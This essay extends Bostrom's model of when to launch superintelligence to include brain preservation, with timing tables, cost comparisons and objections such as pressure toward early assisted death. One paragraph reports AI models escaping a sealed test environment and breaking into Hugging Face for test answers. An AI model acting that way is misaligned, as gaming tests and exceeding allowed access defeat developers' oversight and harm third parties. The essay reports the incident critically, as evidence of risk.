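| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

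The paper lists 14.3 years in the table's top right cell, but a commenter found that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4. The longest delays in the table occur when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

### Lives forfeited during a delay

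Commenters asked why the paper ignored preservation. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the launch delay that is best for people now alive, though progress in longevity medicine would be better. He did not say by how much. The calculations that follow extend his model and do not come from any published source.

Suppose that AI would have gone well, and that N people die during a year of delay. Without preservation, all of them forfeit the long life they would have had. If a share c of them undergo preservation, and each preserved person has a chance p of revival, the expected number of lives forfeited falls to

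N(1 − cp).

Here p is the chance of revival if AI goes well, which equals the overall chance of revival divided by the chance that AI goes well. If the overall chance of revival is 8% and AI has an 80% chance of going well, p is 10%.

With N = 62 million, c = 1% and p = 10%, preservation would recover 62,000 people for each year of delay, or 0.1% of those who died. At 170,000 deaths a day, launching nine hours earlier would save as many. Even this small effect would require coverage more than 10,000 times today's.

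Only the product cp matters. Preserving half of the people who die and reviving half of those would recover a quarter of the lives, as would preserving everyone and reviving a quarter.

### When a ten-year wait pays

For someone alive today, the years before the launch are few compared with 1,400, so this calculation leaves them out. If the launch happens now, that person's chance of a long life is 1 − x₀.

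If the launch happens after T years, this person has a chance S of living to see it. With probability 1 − S they die first, and then they have a chance cp of preservation followed by revival. In both cases the launch must also go well, which has a probability of 1 − x_T. Waiting is therefore better if

(1 − x_T)[S + (1 − S)cp] > 1 − x₀.

If AI carries a 20% risk today, launching it now gives a person an 80% chance of a long life. At Bostrom's mortality rate of 1/40 a year, the chance of surviving a ten-year wait is S = e^(−10/40) ≈ 0.78. Without preservation, a person who waits therefore has only a 78% chance of a long life even if the wait makes AI perfectly safe, so no reduction in risk can justify waiting.

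If cp is 25%, the term in square brackets rises to 0.779 + 0.221 × 0.25 ≈ 0.834. Waiting is then worthwhile if 1 − x_T is greater than 0.80/0.834 ≈ 0.96, so the risk has to fall from 20% to below about 4%. Waiting can be worthwhile only if the term in brackets exceeds 0.80, which requires a cp of more than about 10%. In the example with c = 1% and p = 10%, cp is 0.1%, about a hundredth of that.

The risk would have to fall by about 15% a year to reach 4% in ten years. If it fell by 10% a year, which Bostrom calls moderate progress, it would still be 7% after ten years, and cp would have to reach 37%.

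A shorter wait might still be worthwhile. In the full timing formula, preservation changes the chance of living until the launch from e^(−t/40) to e^(−t/40) + (1 − e^(−t/40))cp. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay was about eight months without preservation. With preservation, it is 3.2 years if cp is 25%, but only about three days longer than the original eight months if cp is 0.1%.

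The basic model implies that we should launch immediately at a 50% risk falling by 1% a year. One commenter called this absurd if a superintelligence could probably recover people from preserved brains. In the extended model, waiting becomes better only when cp reaches about a half. The commenter may be right about what a superintelligence could do, but for waiting to be better, most people who die would also have to be preserved.

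### Why the mortality rate matters so much

The 2.5% mortality rate is more than three times the actual rate. INED's *All countries*, a table the French demographic institute bases on United Nations data, puts the world's death rate at 7.7 per 1,000 people a year, or 0.77%. At that rate, about 93% of people would live through a ten-year delay.

The table shows how far the risk would have to fall in ten years, from 20% today, for the wait to pay.

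| Yearly mortality | No preservation | cp = 0.1% | cp = 25% | cp = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | No fall is enough | No fall is enough | Below 4.1% | Below 10.1% |
| 0.77% | Below 13.6% | Below 13.6% | Below 15.3% | Below 16.9% |

At the real death rate, the wait can be worthwhile even without preservation, because the risk would have to fall by only about 4% a year to get below 13.6%. Preservation with a cp of 25% makes this condition slightly easier to meet, and with a cp of 0.1% it moves the threshold by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

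Correcting the annual mortality rate from 2.5% to 0.77% strengthens the case for waiting more than any realistic amount of preservation would. At 2.5% mortality, cp would have to be about 67% to give people as good a chance of reaching a launch ten years away as they have at 0.77%. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, using the lower rate in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. A cp of 25% would then add about three more years.

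The two rates differ because most people die old. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% correctly gives the average person about 40 more years, but it also implies that 22% of people die in the next ten years, including 22% of ten-year-olds. A typical 30-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade and much more likely to die in the 2070s. The constant rate counts many of those later deaths as happening during the delay, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

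The lower rate, 0.77% a year, by contrast underestimates deaths. If it stayed constant, people would live another 130 years on average. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2026) explains that this kind of figure is a crude rate, not adjusted for a population's age structure. Births keep adding young people to the world's population, while the people now alive only get older, so their death rate will rise during a delay. The error is small for a ten-year wait, where 0.77% is much the better choice, but it would be serious for a wait of 40 years.

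People can also differ greatly from the average. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. Preservation matters most to them because they lose most from a delay, but it would have to work very well to make the delay good for them. Suppose the risk from AI today is 20%, and take someone with a 40% chance of living ten more years who has already arranged preservation, so that c is 100%. Even if a ten-year wait removed all the risk, it would be in their interest only if p were above 67%. For someone with a 98% chance of living ten more years, the same wait is worthwhile without preservation if it lowers the risk to below about 18%.

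### What near-perfect preservation could do

Bostrom modeled a steep fall in mortality, though not preservation itself. In his scenario, the death rate drops by 97%, from 1/40 to 1/1,400 a year, as soon as advanced AI is ready and before anyone launches it. Over short delays, preservation has much the same effect on the chance of reaching a long life as cutting mortality by the fraction cp. His results therefore roughly show what preservation could achieve if almost everyone who died were preserved and almost all of them were later revived.

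These results come from a more elaborate model, in which researchers learn fastest when they first have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AI is ready now. The risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. Life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, and people are somewhat averse to risking years of life. They also discount the future, so a year of life counts for less the later it comes.

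| Risk when AI is ready | Best pause, normal mortality, 3% discount rate | Mortality falls 97%, 3% discount rate | Mortality falls 97%, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

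At a 3% discount rate, nearly abolishing death does not lengthen the best pause if the risk is 20%, but it adds five years if the risk is 50% and nearly 12 if it is 80%. The pauses in the last column are longer partly because of the lower discount rate, not only because of the change in mortality.

Several pauses are exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because that is when safety progress slows down. In the first 1.3 years, a 20% risk falls to about 10.5%, but another year of work would remove only half a percentage point. Postponing the launch by a year also makes everything after it worth about 3% less, and the extra year of ordinary life makes up for only part of that loss. The remaining loss outweighs the small gain in safety, so a longer pause isn't worthwhile even if almost nobody dies during it.

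This result depends on how quickly safety progress slows. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead of 5% in the five-year phase, then at a 20% risk the drop in mortality would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 3.3. Preservation therefore helps most when safety work is slow but still productive, because people then have a reason to use the extra time.

### Discounting and the years a preserved person misses

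Without discounting, perfect preservation would have a much larger effect. If cp were 100%, nobody would lose a long life by dying before launch. The waiting condition would reduce to x_T < x₀, so any delay that lowered the risk at all would be worthwhile, however long it took. With discounting, waiting still has a drawback, because everyone's better life starts later.

Discounting can also favour a later launch. In the basic timing model, the best delay was eight months for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. A 3% discount rate lengthens that delay to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries count for less and surviving the next few decades matters more. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, launching immediately is best at the same discount rate, because waiting postpones a large improvement.

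Preservation is also worse than lower mortality because a preserved person does not live through the wait. Suppose a grandmother would have died in the second year of a ten-year delay. If medicine keeps her alive, she has eight more years with her family and is still alive at the launch. If she is preserved instead, she misses those eight years of her grandchildren's lives.

She may also not be revived until long after the launch. If revival came 30 years later, a 3% discount rate would reduce the value of her new life to about 41% of its value at the launch. A cp of 25% would then be worth about as much as a cp of 10% with immediate revival, or 16% if the discount rate were 1.5%. For pauses of more than a few years, the figures for a steep fall in mortality are therefore a generous estimate of what preservation could do.

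### People who are not yet alive

All these calculations count only people now alive. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition the model does not include.

A small concern for future people can lengthen the best delay more than preservation does. A commenter who rebuilt Bostrom's basic model asked how long people would wait if they would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and people still expected to live about 1,000 years. At the same mortality rate, preservation with a cp of 25% lengthened the best delay to only 3.2 years. Someone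 who gives modest weight to future generations may therefore favour a long delay whether or not anyone preserves brains.

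## The proposal to expand preservation, and objections to it

In August 2026 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston proposed brain preservation as a safer alternative to gambling on AI for cures. He takes the hope of such cures seriously. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks it will be possible to cure most diseases in five to ten years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked of curing all of them within a decade or so. But Zeleznikow-Johnston worries about the risks people will accept to get those cures.

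His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone alive is going to die, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths.
2. People who face certain death can reasonably take a large risk for the chance of a much longer life.
3. Building AI quickly is such a risk, because developers cannot reliably give it the goals they intend.
4. Preservation makes death less certain.
5. People who could be preserved would therefore have less reason to gamble on AI.
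6. More research and funding would improve the odds of preservation, and so weaken the case for haste.

The second premise comes from Bostrom's comparison of 40 remaining years of life with 1,400, although Zeleznikow-Johnston notes that Bostrom has not endorsed faster AI as a policy. To support the third premise, Zeleznikow-Johnston describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The models found an accidental way out of their sealed test environment and spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they guessed that it held the answers to the test. The incident shows that models can pursue a score in ways their developers didn't want, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

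The argument is weakest between the fourth and fifth premises. Zeleznikow-Johnston asks readers to imagine being sure they will still be around in fifty years, whatever happens with AI. Such a person would have little reason to gamble, but preservation offers nobody that assurance. The medians he cites from surveys of neuroscientists and doctors assume excellent preservation and leave out most of what could go wrong. A person with a 5% chance of revival is still very likely to die for good, and at today's coverage preservation would justify almost no extra delay.

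He is more persuasive about consistency. If superintelligence will soon have almost unlimited power over biology, he finds it odd to consider a well-preserved brain beyond saving. He expects uploading such a brain with AI's help to be considerably easier than reversing ageing in a living body. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, joked that only a "precisely calibrated" belief in future technology would make cryonics useless while letting AI extend lives. Such a belief can be sensible, though, because a badly preserved brain may no longer contain the person, as a living patient's brain does. The consistency argument is therefore much stronger for a brain fixed within minutes of death than for one found two days later.

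### Motives for racing

Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death is the main reason AI companies are racing. Their leaders are middle-aged and can expect decades more of ordinary life, so a year's delay would matter little to them. He thinks money and power are likelier motives, but "people are dying" is a much more acceptable reason to give in public. The investor Marc Andreessen has called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

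Fear of death may matter more to some of AI's supporters. Alex P, in *Alex P's Shortform*, reports that people in anti-ageing circles commonly expect AI to cure ageing and dismiss concerns about its safety. Alex P suggests that real progress against ageing would make them less resistant to slowing AI. Zeleznikow-Johnston makes the same argument about preservation. Alex P's report is one person's impression of one community, but it identifies a group that preservation might make more willing to slow AI.

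If a company racing for money cites saving lives mostly as a justification, weakening that justification will not stop it. The company could say instead that a less careful rival would build advanced AI first. Voters and legislators are a better audience, because they have to decide whether a pause is worth the deaths it would cause. Their beliefs about preservation could influence that decision long before many people had been preserved.

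Campaigning for preservation might also make people more impatient for advanced AI. One commenter hoped that a society more committed to preserving life would be less willing to race towards dangerous AI. Another replied that cryonics can also stand for "I really want to live forever", which some people who want faster AI also say. Researchers could test this by telling half of a survey's respondents about preservation and asking all of them how fast AI should advance.

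### Earlier versions and replies

Yudkowsky and Soares had already made a more forceful version of the argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book calls for a global ban on superintelligence. They expect a rushed superintelligence to kill the sick people it was supposed to save, and would rather speed up biomedical research, narrow medical AI, and preservation. Anyone willing to risk the world for personal immortality should sign up for preservation too, they write, because it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence.

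That comparison depends on their pessimism. If AI is almost certain to kill everyone, a 5% chance of revival is an improvement. To someone who puts the risk at 20%, and so sees an 80% chance that AI will bring a cure, preservation looks like a poor substitute. Zeleznikow-Johnston does not assume that AI will probably kill everyone, so his version needs preservation to work much better.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that his reasoning also supports cryonics, with the chance that cryonics fails replacing the risk from AI. Cryonics is the better gamble in one respect, because preservation after a natural death doesn't risk any of a person's remaining years, while launching AI risks the 40 years an average person has left and everyone else's remaining years too.

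Zeleznikow-Johnston complains that Bostrom neglected preservation and uploading by labelling them "arcane". Bostrom's paper does not analyse either, but the complaint about the label is only partly fair for uploading and wrong for preservation. The paper uses "arcane" for subjects such as theology, aliens and digital minds with moral status. An uploaded patient would be a digital mind, though the paper describes uploading itself as a more radical possibility that its argument does not need. The paper never mentions preservation, and Bostrom said in the online discussion that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best delay from a "mundane" perspective, the opposite of an arcane one.

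The Cryonics Society called Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay unusually original but fairly described it as speculative commentary, not a research result. This assessment is notable because the society promotes cryonics and has good reason to like the essay's conclusion.

### What expansion would involve

Zeleznikow-Johnston wants money for research into whether preservation works and, if it does, for making it cheap and easy to get. He most looks forward to someone decoding a memory from a preserved brain, which he says researchers in the field expect within five years. One online commenter suggested starting with roundworms. If scientists could emulate an individual worm, they would know what information a brain has to keep and could check whether preservation keeps it, long before anyone could scan a whole human brain. Some of the groundwork exists, including the worm's wiring diagram and the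 vitrification experiments on mouse and rabbit brains.

Providers would also have to verify their results. Zeleznikow-Johnston hopes that wide adoption of better checks would narrow the gap between the ideal cases in his surveys and what happens to real patients. Andrew Critch's test of randomly chosen slices from a rat brain is a good model for these checks. The best whole human brain Song had seen did not pass Ken Hayworth's inspection, so at first clients might mainly learn from the checks how much preservation still needs to improve.

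A larger service would need many more trained teams, and laws that let doctors give a blood thinner before death and let the teams begin promptly afterward. Several American states already allow the planned deaths that suit fixation best.

Public money already supports connectome research, which would help with revival. Paying to preserve people would be a bigger step. A health service normally wants to know how many patients a treatment helps, and nobody can measure that for preservation until someone has been revived. Until then, the service would have to accept well-preserved brain structure as a substitute measure, which is another reason to begin with research and verification.

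Preservation companies are already making their case to people worried about AI. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* was written by someone Nectome hired after liking their earlier essay. A company that sells preservation has an interest in persuading people that AI makes it more urgent.

### Low demand

In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom called the social obstacles to cryonics "formidable". He thinks there is a reasonable chance that the technology has been good enough for decades, yet hardly anyone has used it. People may be put off by the prospect of leaving their friends, work and society for an unknown time. If he is right, better science alone will not create much demand. He thinks more people would want longevity medicine, although its progress has been slow.

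*We Don't Have To Die*, an older post on the blog Overcoming Bias, estimates that with a million customers instead of a thousand, preservation would cost a tenth as much and be ten times as reliable, which might in turn attract more customers. But the first large group would have to sign up before those gains arrived, and even free preservation has attracted few people. A public programme could pay for that group, but a government would need better evidence than anyone now has. Hospitals might also attract more people than cryonics organisations have, because patients already trust them.

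The commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* concluded instead from low demand that few people seriously believe in racing to save the dying, because otherwise more of them would sign up. Another commenter explained not signing up by saying that nobody can revive even a frozen mouse, and that storage might lose power during the upheaval AI could bring. Storage in liquid nitrogen depends more on regular deliveries than on electricity, but upheaval could stop deliveries too. People can therefore sincerely want AI to save lives while having little faith in preservation.

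A commenter who favours faster AI accepted that cryonics was worth supporting but saw no realistic way to persuade everyone to sign up. The commenter cared about nearly everyone on Earth, so a remedy that only a few would accept was not enough. Curing ageing would also spare people the decline before death, which preserved people still go through. Both points are correct. Zeleznikow-Johnston could answer that preservation is for people who would otherwise die before the cures arrive, and that he would still welcome the cures.

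The deeper disagreement was about whether delaying AI makes it safer. The commenter doubted that even a long delay would reduce the danger by more than a tiny amount, while an opponent thought a well-timed pause of five years could halve it. Preservation reduces the number of lives lost during a delay, but it cannot settle this disagreement, because a delay that brings no extra safety is a waste even if few lives are lost. The opponent also did not expect cryonics to make much difference unless it became extremely cheap.

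They also disagreed about how much people mind dying in old age. The opponent thought most people accept death after a long and healthy life, and care more that their children grow up and have normal lives. The first commenter pointed to the huge sums societies spend on medicine for older people. If the opponent is right, that would help explain why so few people buy preservation, but it would also make the promise of curing ageing a weaker public argument for haste.

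### If AI goes badly, or never arrives

Preservation would not protect people from an AI that kills everyone, because no one would be left to revive them. Zeleznikow-Johnston wants preservation to make people more willing to wait until AI is safe, so his case does not depend on such protection.

Delaying advanced AI would benefit people in storage if it made AI safer by enough to outweigh the added risk of storage failure. Suppose storage fails for 1% of them each year, and they need advanced AI to be revived. A ten-year delay would reduce their chance of revival by about a tenth. If the risk from AI is 20% today, the delay would still improve their chance as long as it brought that risk below about 11.5%. A dying person without preservation would not live to benefit from the delay, however safe AI became.

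Some bad outcomes could be worse than death. One commenter objected that Bostrom's comparison leaves out a future in which a few people control AI and use it to dominate everyone else. These people might revive someone in storage for their own purposes, and the stored person could not resist or escape. Nectome's cremation option would help only if staff recognised the danger in time and could still act.

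The proposal also relies on advanced AI, which it would delay. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" restore someone from an appropriately preserved brain. That is a good reason to expect revival only if the pause eventually ends. Without advanced AI, revival might take a century or more to become possible, and many brains might not stay preserved that long.

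Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become permanent, because people might put off the launch a little longer each time the date arrived. Preservation could make this more likely, because people who felt less threatened by death would push less hard to end the pause, and those already in storage could not campaign to end it. Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice and say it would be a tragedy never to build smarter minds. But a ban strong enough to satisfy them might still never be lifted.

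Even if everyone who died during a pause could later be revived, governments would still have to weigh the pause's other dangers. Those Bostrom lists include AI work moving into secret or military projects, an economic recession, and enforcement that makes the world more authoritarian.

### Better uses of the money

For a donor choosing between preservation and ordinary medicine, mosquito nets are usually a better use of the money. Zeleznikow-Johnston partly answers this objection by asking for a negligible fraction of the investment going into AI companies, which investors would not otherwise have spent on mosquito nets. That answer doesn't work for a government or a charity with a fixed budget, because money it spends on preservation could have gone to medicine.

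Preservation also competes for donations with work that makes AI safer directly. In a discussion of preservation as a cause for donors, one participant agreed that it would be better to cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion, if anyone could find a way to do it. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 820,000 lives on average, at roughly $120 to $1,200 each. At $45,000 per person and a 5% chance of revival, preservation costs $900,000 per expected revival.

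On those figures, someone whose main concern is AI risk should fund preservation only if doing so would make it politically easier to slow AI development, and nobody has measured whether it would. Research is the easiest spending to defend, because a few million dollars could show whether the rest of the programme is worth funding.

### Who would still lose

A large preservation programme would still leave out many of the people who die during a delay. One commenter on Nectome's plans pointed out that a young and healthy person is more likely to die in an accident than from a terminal illness. The company replied that many customers are thinking of their parents or grandparents, and that customers can transfer a preservation to someone else. That helps older relatives, but not a young person killed in a car crash. Cryonics might still preserve that person, but the wait between death and preservation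 could ruin the brain.

Distance causes similar delays. People with dementia usually do not qualify for a planned death, and people who reject assisted dying will not choose one. Both groups would probably have a lower chance of revival.

Poor people have more to lose from a delay in advanced AI because, as Bostrom notes, they have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. Almost none of them could afford preservation at current prices. If governments slowed AI and left preservation to the market, rich people would be more likely to live until advanced AI arrived, and more able to pay for preservation in case they didn't. A fair programme would have to be free or nearly free, and reach places that have no providers today.

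Many people also don't want to live for centuries. A commenter on Bostrom's paper observed that religious and conservative people often distrust the pursuit of immortality, and that educated people who are less religious may bring up Frankenstein or the Tower of Babel. People with these views might still be very glad of a cure for cancer at 55. Delaying advanced AI would deprive them of that cure, and preservation wouldn't make up for the loss because they don't want the long future it offers.

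### What a small chance of revival is worth

Suppose governments delay AI by two years, and a 60-year-old woman dies of pancreatic cancer in the second year. Launching on time would have carried a 20% risk of killing everyone but would otherwise have cured her, so the delay took away an 80% chance of a cure. If preservation gives her a 5% chance of revival, it makes up for only a sixteenth of the chance she lost.

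A better answer to her is that the launch would have endangered everyone else. A patient has a strong claim to treatment, but not normally to one with a one-in-five chance of killing her neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families. The sick might not all want the same thing. Bostrom suggests that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later launch, and that younger people who love their parents may prefer an earlier one. He thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out.

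Some people would give the woman's claim extra weight because she is among the worst off. Bostrom shows that this generally favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick cannot wait. Others think that someone who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life, so losing more of it matters less. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people seem to disagree. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

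If the woman refuses preservation, she gives up only what it offered her. If a town builds a dam that floods a valley and offers each displaced family a lottery ticket as compensation, a family that turns down the ticket has not given up its claim to the house. Refusal would matter more if preservation were free, nearby and 90% likely to work, because she would then be turning down nearly everything the delay had taken from her. Even then, her reasons would count. If she believes that an emulation would be a copy of her and not her, emulation is worth nothing to her, however likely it is to work. If she could get good preservation only through an assisted death that she thinks is wrong, she never had an offer she could accept in good conscience.

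### Pressure to die earlier

Planned deaths give the best preservation, so a programme that promoted preservation would also give people a reason to die sooner. *A case for developing aldehyde stabilized cryopreservation* describes someone who has watched a parent's brain shrink on yearly scans and now faces the same disease. Until recently, this person's only choices were early euthanasia or letting the disease take its course. Preservation gives them a reason to choose early euthanasia, because the disease destroys more of the brain the longer they wait.

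Giving up good years to be preserved sooner can look attractive even when the chance of revival is small. Suppose a man with early dementia has three good years left, and being preserved now would give him a better chance of revival than waiting. If he expects to live another 1,400 years after revival, an improvement of just 0.2 percentage points adds about three years to his life on average. Bostrom's comparison of lifespans makes a large gamble on AI look reasonable in the same way. Zeleznikow-Johnston wants preservation to make people less willing to take that gamble, but preservation could lead some of them to give up good years for a chance of revival that nobody can measure.

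American legal rules on mental capacity and prognosis limit this danger, but they also exclude people with dementia, so supporters of preservation have a reason to want the rules relaxed. Relatives could add to the pressure, especially if they were paying for care or believed they were saving someone they loved. In the study of patients over 80, the people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up some of their remaining time.

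Some safeguards are straightforward. Doctors who approve an assisted death should have no financial or other connection with the preservation company, which should not earn more if the patient dies sooner. Patients should be able to cancel at any point without losing their money. Providers should also offer preservation after a natural death, so that nobody has to die early to be preserved. But as long as a planned death preserves the brain better than a natural one, some patients will still have a reason to bring their deaths forward.
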